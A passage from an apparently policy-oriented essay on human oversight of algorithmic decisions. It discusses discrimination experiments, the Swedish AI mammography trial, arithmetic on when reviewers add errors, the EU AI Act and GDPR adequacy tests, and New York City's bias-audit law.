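The second criticism is that human oversight shields the people who chose the software from blame. Detroit's police arrested a Black man after a plainly wrong facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Managers and vendors had decided to use such a system, but the detective and his commanding officer were punished. Green sees a similar evasion in the Wisconsin case, where the court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges.

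The second criticism would hold even if reviewers were excellent, since careful review can't make up for an unjust purpose. The first is an empirical claim and has exceptions. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most of the research is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Such studies can show how reviewers go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary office.

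### Experiments with recruiters and lenders

The largest recent experiment on discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

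Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI and 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and more weakly favouring Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning apparently made no difference. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no gender preference, and those using the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not remove participants' bias over nationality.

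Participants often ignored the models' advice, though. Even when a model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either model every time. Still, the little advice they accepted was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

The stakes were a few euros and no real jobs were affected, but follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals make the result easier to believe. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override the software and whether their past decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*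 (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that individual oversight is not enough without technical and organisational measures around it.

Recruiters can defer to AI much more than this. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. They did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI chose equally across racial groups, but with biased advice they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. The gap between 55% and 90% may exist because four of the five candidates in Washington had equal credentials, so the advice was an easy way to break a tie. The European applicants differed in up to six characteristics, and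 the participants had opinions about all of them.

Results from medicine are mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who couldn't consult it. The doctors who could either rejected good answers or never got the model to produce them.

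### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes ideal human oversight as intervening when an output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. These are separate skills, and a calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the second matters so much.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 30% of the errors, which leaves 70. But she also wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct results, which adds 45. The arrangement produces 115 errors, 15 more than the system made alone.

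Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and o the share of correct results that she wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o.

In this example the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. To reduce errors overall, the reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the errors, or wrongly override fewer than about 3.3% of the correct results. She has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one, because there are nine right results for every wrong one.

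Better software makes this harder. The table keeps the reviewer's skill the same and changes what she has to review.

| What she reviews | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct results overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases from a weak system | 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |
| All 1,000 cases from the system above | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| All 1,000 cases from a strong system | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
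| Only 200 doubtful cases from the system above, containing 80 of its errors | 100 | 24 | 6 | 82 |

With the strong system, the reviewer triples the number of errors. If an agency improved its model but kept the same review procedure, the procedure could start to do more harm than good, even though the reviewers were no worse at their jobs.

In the last row, the reviewer is no more skilled than before, but she now helps because she sees mainly cases where the system is likely to be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about public services, that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers and not only on appointing competent ones. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not test any reviewers. Sending the right cases to a reviewer also requires some sign of which results are doubtful, which is missing when a system reports high confidence in a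 wrong result.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is an example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 matches are wrong, and the authorities act only if two reviewers with the same skill as before both confirm a match. If the reviewers judge independently, they reject 51 of the 100 wrong matches, since 1 − 0.7² is 51%. They also reject about 88 of the 900 correct ones. Total errors rise from 100 to about 137, but the number of people the police might wrongly stop falls from 100 to 49. That could well be worthwhile if missing a match does little harm, but not if it lets a kidnapper go. If both reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same faces, the second adds much less protection.

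So a legislature can't tell from the presence of a reviewer whether an arrangement is better than the software alone. It needs estimates of e, c and o, and a view about which errors matter most.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an arrangement that combined radiologists with AI software did better than radiologists alone. The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

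In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Radiologists still read every mammogram, with one reading those that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
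| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 15 for every 1,000 women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also gives the detection rates in the first row. That is about 1,120 readings for every 1,000 women instead of 2,000, so roughly one mammogram in eight would have had a second reader.

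The last row shows the trial's main outcome, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% in such cancers with AI support, and they did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI support prevents these cancers.

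Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* notes other limits of the trial, including that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The trial shows that the new arrangement found more cancers than the old one, but it does not show how much the radiologists added to the software, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone.

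### What the radiologists had that the recruiters lacked

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Radiologists' skill at catching a machine's mistakes therefore can't by itself explain the Swedish result.

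The way the work was organised is a more likely explanation. The Swedish radiologists looked at the actual mammograms, as they would have done without software. The recruiter with forty seconds for each file has time to do little more than glance at the ranking and decide whether to accept it. The software also directed the radiologists' attention by reserving second readings for the minority of mammograms most likely to show cancer, much as in the last row of the arithmetic table.

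Radiologists and researchers can also find out whether a screening decision was right, because a biopsy shows whether most alarms were correct and many missed cancers show up within two years. A hospital that rejects a good nurse, by contrast, never sees how she would have performed. Everyone involved in screening wants to find cancers without frightening healthy women, whereas the professionals in the European experiment felt torn between fairness and their employer's wishes.

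The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show which of these features mattered. The ScreenTrustCAD study tested a different division of work. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this also improved on conventional reading. Radiologists can't defer to a result they haven't seen, so the design protects their first judgement from automation bias. Green describes a related technique as promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The hospital could try this with its recruiter if it gave her enough time to form an opinion.

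Good results in one place may not transfer to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 12 British screening sites tried out Google's mammography system without letting it affect patients' care. The mammograms differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. Software updates can also change the scores a system gives. The study of different versions of the software used in Sweden found that the older version, which the trial used, gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, while a newer version gave 93.5% of them that score. Under the Swedish rule, an update could therefore change which women get a second reader without anyone deciding that it should.

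### Why government agencies are a hard setting

A benefits agency lacks most of what helped the radiologists. Engstrom and Haim (2023), in *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design*, worry most about AI's steady spread into areas of government where officials use discretion and the law has long tolerated less than full accountability. A caseworker who decides whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment can't check that decision against a later test result, as a radiologist can with a biopsy. Two careful caseworkers might disagree, and it may be unclear which one is wrong.

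Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of an agency that pays unemployment benefits. Many junior officials apply its rules, and even without software they make mistakes and treat similar claims differently. An algorithm might help by flagging the inconsistencies. But the agency must get its staff to trust the software and use it properly, and it must decide which tasks it can automate without denying claimants a fair hearing.

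Outsiders have trouble enforcing good practice in such an office. Courts see only occasional cases and look for a mistake in each, so they can miss a badly chosen cut-off that slightly affects thousands of claims. Legislators can't predict which safeguards will work in an office they have never visited. Engstrom and Haim describe two related weaknesses in most accountability schemes. The "snapshot" problem is that the schemes assess a system at one moment. The "bookend" problem is that they concentrate on approval beforehand and challenges afterwards, with little attention to the daily work in between. During that period, a new model version or a rise in the caseload could stop an oversight procedure from working.

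The history of American disability benefits supports this view. Haim writes that repeated reforms and court cases failed to fix the programme's decisions, and that agencies' own quality controls have sometimes done better. He therefore trusts internal rules on how officials work with an algorithm's output, including continuous evaluation and updating, more than a bare requirement to keep a human in the loop.

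An obvious weakness of internal rules is that the agency writes them for itself. Haim lists staff resistance, misaligned incentives and conflicting goals among the obstacles, and he still wants outside law to require transparency and some independent supervision. A minister who has promised to be tough on fraud may have little interest in an internal audit of wrongful suspensions. The comparison with medicine is probably weakest here, because Swedish radiologists had good reason to publish the cancers they missed, whereas an agency may prefer not to count its errors.

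### Green's alternative

Green would shift the main decision from the caseworker to people with more power, who would make it before the agency adopts the software. He calls this two-stage process institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing by showing that society should not ban the use outright, that the algorithm is reliable for the task, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on discretion. Green would rely mainly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the prediction problem is narrow, and would keep an unreliable algorithm away from decisions that need a lot of individual judgement. Between these extremes, the agency should combine people and software only if research shows that the combination improves decisions. The research would start with laboratory studies of members of the public, then study the officials who will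 use the tool, and monitoring would continue after adoption.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. Federal agencies could use the existing procedure for new regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

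The Swedish screening programme could easily pass the first stage. The generic model in the European experiment would fail it, because the tests would show reviewers passing on its bias. The AI Act doesn't clearly require such a test. It requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" and lists abilities they should have, but it doesn't set a share of errors they should catch. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act should make tests of human oversight compulsory.

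The benefits agency could run a small, inexpensive test. It could take 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it now knows, including 40 that the score got wrong, and ask caseworkers to review them under their normal time limits. Counting how many of the 40 they corrected and how many of the other 160 they changed from right to wrong would give rough values for c and o, though caseworkers who knew about the test might take more care than usual. The test would work less well for discretionary decisions, because the agency would first have to agree on what counts as correct.

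Two parts of Green's proposal are harder to defend. He would keep decisions with people unless the agency can prove that the algorithm helps. But the European professionals discriminated by gender and nationality without AI, and a long wait for proof would leave applicants exposed to those biases. He would also require democratic approval, which offers limited protection to groups with few votes. A council could learn from an honest report that a fraud score will wrongly suspend 50 families a year, and still approve the score because it is popular with everyone else.

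## How law defines an adequate arrangement, and whether anyone can check it

A council that approves a fraud score despite those 50 families has at least decided openly how much harm to accept. Most European statutes require "appropriate" measures, "acceptable" risk or "reasonable" mitigation without setting an amount, so somebody has to decide what the word means in a particular agency or hospital. How well such a law protects people depends on who decides and how much they can find out.

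### The statutory tests

The GDPR requires any organisation that controls personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures". A hospital that encrypts its job applicants' files but lets the whole recruitment office share one password has a good technical measure but a poor organisational one. When choosing security measures under Article 32, an organisation must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are.

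Under the GDPR, the European Commission can also adopt an "adequacy decision" when it finds that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for organisations to send data there without extra safeguards. The decision for Japan, for example, doesn't mean that any particular Japanese company's arrangements are good enough.

One of the AI Act's several tests is in Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to find its risks and reduce them until the remaining, or "residual", risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but in practice the provider decides first and a public authority may disagree later. Article 9 also covers only the risks that the provider can reasonably address through the system's design or through technical information for deployers. The benefits agency's queue would mostly fall outside it, because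 the vendor could warn the agency about the number of flags but couldn't hire its investigators.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, with written procedures for testing, handling data, managing risk and reporting incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes this duty proportionate to the provider's size, but a small provider must still ensure the required level of protection.

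Article 27 puts a duty on certain deployers. Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system, for how long and how often
- the people it is likely to affect and the harms those people might suffer
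- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

An honest assessment by the benefits agency would probably reveal the queue. But Article 27 doesn't limit how long a queue may grow or how many people the agency may wrongly suspend. The agency must send its results to a supervisory authority, but doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead.

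The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks they create for society, such as risks to elections or children, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Because the measures must be effective, an expensive one that changes nothing would not meet the standard. The companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request the companies' data, partly to assess whether the measures are adequate.

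The newest test, in the July amendments, uses the word "adequate". The amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider may not supply a tool intended for this purpose. If the tool has another purpose but such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider therefore must keep up with its competitors and show what happens when people try to misuse its product, but how much reduction is sufficient remains open.

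This ban covers the nudify websites that fit awkwardly under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. It may not cover everything Grok produced, because the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts, and a fake picture of an adult in a bikini could be one. Where a very large platform has a built-in AI system, as X has had with Grok, regulators are to start with the platform's risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the DSA.

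### What applies in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's tests are not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect less than a week earlier, postponed them. The postponement covers Articles 9, 17 and 27 and the duties on human oversight.

| Test | Who has to meet it | Who can overrule them | In force in early December 2026? |
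|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" measures (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Data protection authorities and courts | Yes |
| "Acceptable" residual risk and quality management (AI Act) | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authorities | No: from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (AI Act) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Market surveillance authorities can investigate, but their approval isn't necessary | No: from 2 December 2027 |
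| "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards against intimate images (AI Act) | Providers of systems that can foreseeably produce them | Market surveillance authorities or the EU's AI Office | Yes, since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* |
| "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation (DSA) | Very large platforms and search engines | The European Commission | Yes |

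Some other parts of the AI Act already apply. Its original bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though those whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. The duty to ensure staff "AI literacy" has become weaker, and organisations must now take steps to support it but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

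Some products will be exempt from the high-risk duties when they take effect. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private employer that buys hiring software in 2028 could therefore get an exempt product, though many exemptions may not last long because software companies change their products so often.

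For now, discrimination law and the GDPR are the main laws that apply to a hospital that uses AI to rank nurses. The EU's highest court has explained how judges should decide whether measures are "appropriate" under the GDPR.

### The hacked tax agency

On 15 July 2019 Bulgarian media reported that someone had broken into the computers of the National Revenue Agency and published personal data from them. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman, called VB in the court papers, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody might misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

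The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) decided *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* in December 2023, five and a half years after the regulation began to apply. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) calls it the first judgment specifically about those requirements.

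The Court held that a data breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage the risk of a breach but not to eliminate it. It also lets them demonstrate that their measures comply, which would be pointless if a successful attack were enough to prove otherwise.

But the agency, not VB, had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The Court reasoned that this burden encourages organisations to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people whose data had leaked had to prove what was wrong with the security. The applicants suing Workday in *Mobley* are in roughly that position, because the company and its customers hold the evidence they need.

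A judge decides whether measures were appropriate in two stages. She first identifies the particular risks of a breach, how likely they are and how badly they could affect people. She then asks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the other factors in Article 32. The organisation has some discretion, but she must look beyond how it intended to comply and examine what the measures were, how it applied them and what practical effect they had. In the hospital's case, she would have to consider the shared password as well as the security policy that forbids sharing.

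The Bulgarian court had also asked whether an expert's report was necessary and sufficient to show that the measures were appropriate. The Court of Justice rejected both as general rules. A report may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent public authority has recently reviewed the same measures. And a judge can't simply adopt an expert's conclusion, because people have a right to have an impartial court assess the measures itself. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), the fear that someone may misuse one's data can also count as damage.

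This is a demanding way to apply a vague word, and it suits an arrangement well because judges must examine what people actually did. But the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and left the Bulgarian judges to decide whether the agency's measures had been appropriate. Its judgment therefore sets out how to assess measures but gives no example of appropriate ones.

The method should work best where professional practice is fairly settled. Security specialists broadly agree that a tax agency should encrypt sensitive files and limit who can open them. There is much less agreement about how many honest claimants a fraud score may wrongly flag. A judge could apply the same two stages to the benefits agency, but at the second she would have to choose an acceptable number herself or find one that somebody had already chosen. The burden-of-proof rule rests on the GDPR's accountability principle,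 so it won't automatically apply to claims about the AI Act.

### How standards fill in the open terms

The AI Act relies mainly on harmonised standards to define "acceptable", so that a software company doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to find out what it means. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, which their expert committees draft. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another method, but must then show that that method meets the requirements.

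Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes these standards as a way to translate legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard could specify which kinds of error to count, what data to test on and how to report the results.

The GDPR gives approved codes of conduct and certification schemes less weight than the AI Act gives harmonised standards. An organisation that follows one can use this as "an element" in showing that it complies, but a judge still has to examine the measures. Under the AI Act, anyone who challenges a provider that has followed a harmonised standard must overcome a presumption that the provider complies. The committee that drafts the standard therefore decides more of the question before a case reaches a judge.

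The standards are late, and the European Union's amending regulation lists their delay and the slow creation of national authorities among the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. It also directs the Commission to request further standards, so that manufacturers can satisfy the AI Act and older product safety laws together. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so if the committees fall behind again, companies could face the duties without the standards meant to explain them.

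The standards committees also have a narrower task than some legislators wanted. The failed 2023 amendment from the European Parliament's committees would have made standards cover "sociotechnical aspects" too. A technical standard for fraud scores might require the vendor to report how often the score is wrong. Under the amendment, a standard could perhaps also have required the vendor to test the score with caseworkers under normal time pressure and to state how many flags an investigator can handle each month. The benefits agency would then have had a warning about its queue before it bought the software. But the amendment would also have given standards committees more influence over how public agencies organise their work, and many critics think these committees already decide too much.

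### Whether standards bodies should choose values

Those who would leave these choices to standards bodies can argue that a legislature can't write a test procedure for every kind of AI system, and that amending a statute may take years. Without a common standard, each provider would decide privately how much risk is acceptable. A published standard at least lets outsiders see and criticise that decision. The legislators behind the 2026 amendments also expect standards to reduce legal uncertainty and repeated testing, especially for small companies that can't afford a legal team. Elected politicians keep some control, because they write the requirements and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet them.

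The case against relying on technical standards is that many of the requirements involve values that engineers have no special authority to settle. Tartaro, in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sassari, argues that technical standards cannot provide the technical means to implement vague and contestable requirements. In the dispute over the COMPAS score, for example, engineering expertise can't settle whether a court owes defendants equal error rates or equally reliable flags. A standards committee that picks one makes a political choice in a technical document, but telling providers only to consider fairness gives them no new guidance.

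Participation is also unequal. A large software company can pay an employee to attend several years of meetings, while people who live on benefits mostly can't attend at all. An open invitation to the committee would change little unless somebody also paid for their time and gave them expert help.

The objection is stronger against standards that set thresholds than against those that set methods. A committee could reasonably require every vendor of a score for defendants to publish both fairness measures, calculated by a common method, and let a legislature choose between them. That would leave standards bodies plenty of useful work, but vendors that want to know whether their products are lawful will probably keep pressing committees to choose a number.

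The Act treats general-purpose models somewhat differently. Their developers can follow a code of practice, though following it creates no presumption that they comply with the Act. Since July 2026, the Commission has had to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Having a named judge and a published conclusion makes the decision easier to dispute.

### New York's bias audits

New York City instead required measurement without setting a standard. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must measure how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A poor result does not make the tool unlawful under this law, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The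 city hoped that job seekers would use the information to decide where to apply, and that publicity would encourage employers to choose fairer software.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths guideline in American employment practice.

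In October and November 2023, soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the results (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
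| Had no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

We can't conclude from these figures that about 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law might apply to only one of two employers using identical software. If our hospital were in New York, it could say that its recruiter gives more weight to interviews than to the ranking, and publish nothing. An outsider can't see how the recruiter weighs them.

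There are other innocent explanations. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done an audit and hidden the results. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a rate of compliance without knowing how many employers the law covered. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city.

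Most of the study's sample came from employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Employers have a good reason to keep poor results to themselves. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding poor results. The same incentive is behind the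 advice to American companies to run their bias tests under a lawyer's direction.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is hard to say whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

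### What the audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the other study's 9 ratios in 386, because it is a share of audits rather than of ratios. An audit with twenty ratios is included in the 53% even if only one of them is below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also had many more reports than the other study.

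Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had to leave them out of the ratios. Suppose the software selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. Now add 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the software had accepted those 50 women, the ratio would be about 1.27.

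More generally, if a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom went through, and *x* applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the audits with enough information and found that the true figure could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They accept that the applicants whose race or sex is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers may present as proof of fairness.

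European auditors may find this information easier to obtain. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias, but only if other data wouldn't work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. However, the provision doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

Other audits used data that revealed little about any real workplace. An auditor may use invented "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores. An employer may also rely on figures pooled from several companies that use the same tool, even if few or none of the applicants applied to that employer. Pooling is convenient for a vendor with many customers, but the combined figures don't show how each customer uses the tool.

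For software that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply to the hospital, and 75 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But the hospital considers only the top 30 applicants, who are 24 men and 6 women. The selection rates are therefore 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The auditor could follow the rules exactly and publish the first ratio, even though the second reflects who gets an interview.

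A good auditor can examine more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors carry out Local Law 144 audits, requires the auditor to examine the company's governance and its own risk assessment before the statistical test. But Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer pays for the audit, so an auditor who asks difficult questions could lose work to one who doesn't.

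### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

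These are potential breaches, and a review of 32 companies can't show how common breaches are across the city. But the difference between 1 and 17 is large enough to suggest that the department's count was low because of how it looked for breaches. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Wright and colleagues had the same difficulty, though a government department should be able to ask questions that students can't.

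As of 2024, the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, so enforcement depended on complaints. Job applicants could not sue under the law either. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to file a complaint. A very quick rejection, like Derek Mobley's, might make her suspicious, but most rejections don't offer that clue.

According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. DCI carries out these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city is also still gathering basic facts, and the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

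### The charge of regulatory managerialism

Local Law 144 looks like a clear example of regulatory managerialism, Cohen and Waldman's name for regulation that copies private management. An employer hires an auditor, the auditor fills in a table, and the employer posts it on its website. The hospital with 24 men and 6 women on its shortlist can follow this procedure and carry on as before. On this view, companies are comfortable with audits, risk scores and impact assessments because they resemble the paperwork they already produce for themselves.

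Kaminski (2023) makes this criticism more specific in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Risk regulation is usually designed to fix a technology's problems on the assumption that an organisation will adopt it, although sometimes nobody should use it. It works best for harms that people can count, and it can make policy decisions look like technical ones. It tends to leave injured people without compensation, and attempts to make it more responsive are open to capture by the industry.

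Several of the AI Act's provisions are vulnerable to this criticism. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance and no outside body has to confirm the result. The AI Office is to supply deployers with a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool, so that they can complete the fundamental-rights assessment "in a simplified manner". The questionnaire could help a small clinic that has never done such an assessment, but it could also let a large agency finish one quickly without speaking to any claimants.

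Kaminski does not think that all risk regulation works in the same way, and distinguishes at least four versions:

- In the quantitative version, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, officials rely heavily on calculations of risk.
- In the democratic version, an assessment is a means of public oversight. The US National Environmental Policy Act is the model.
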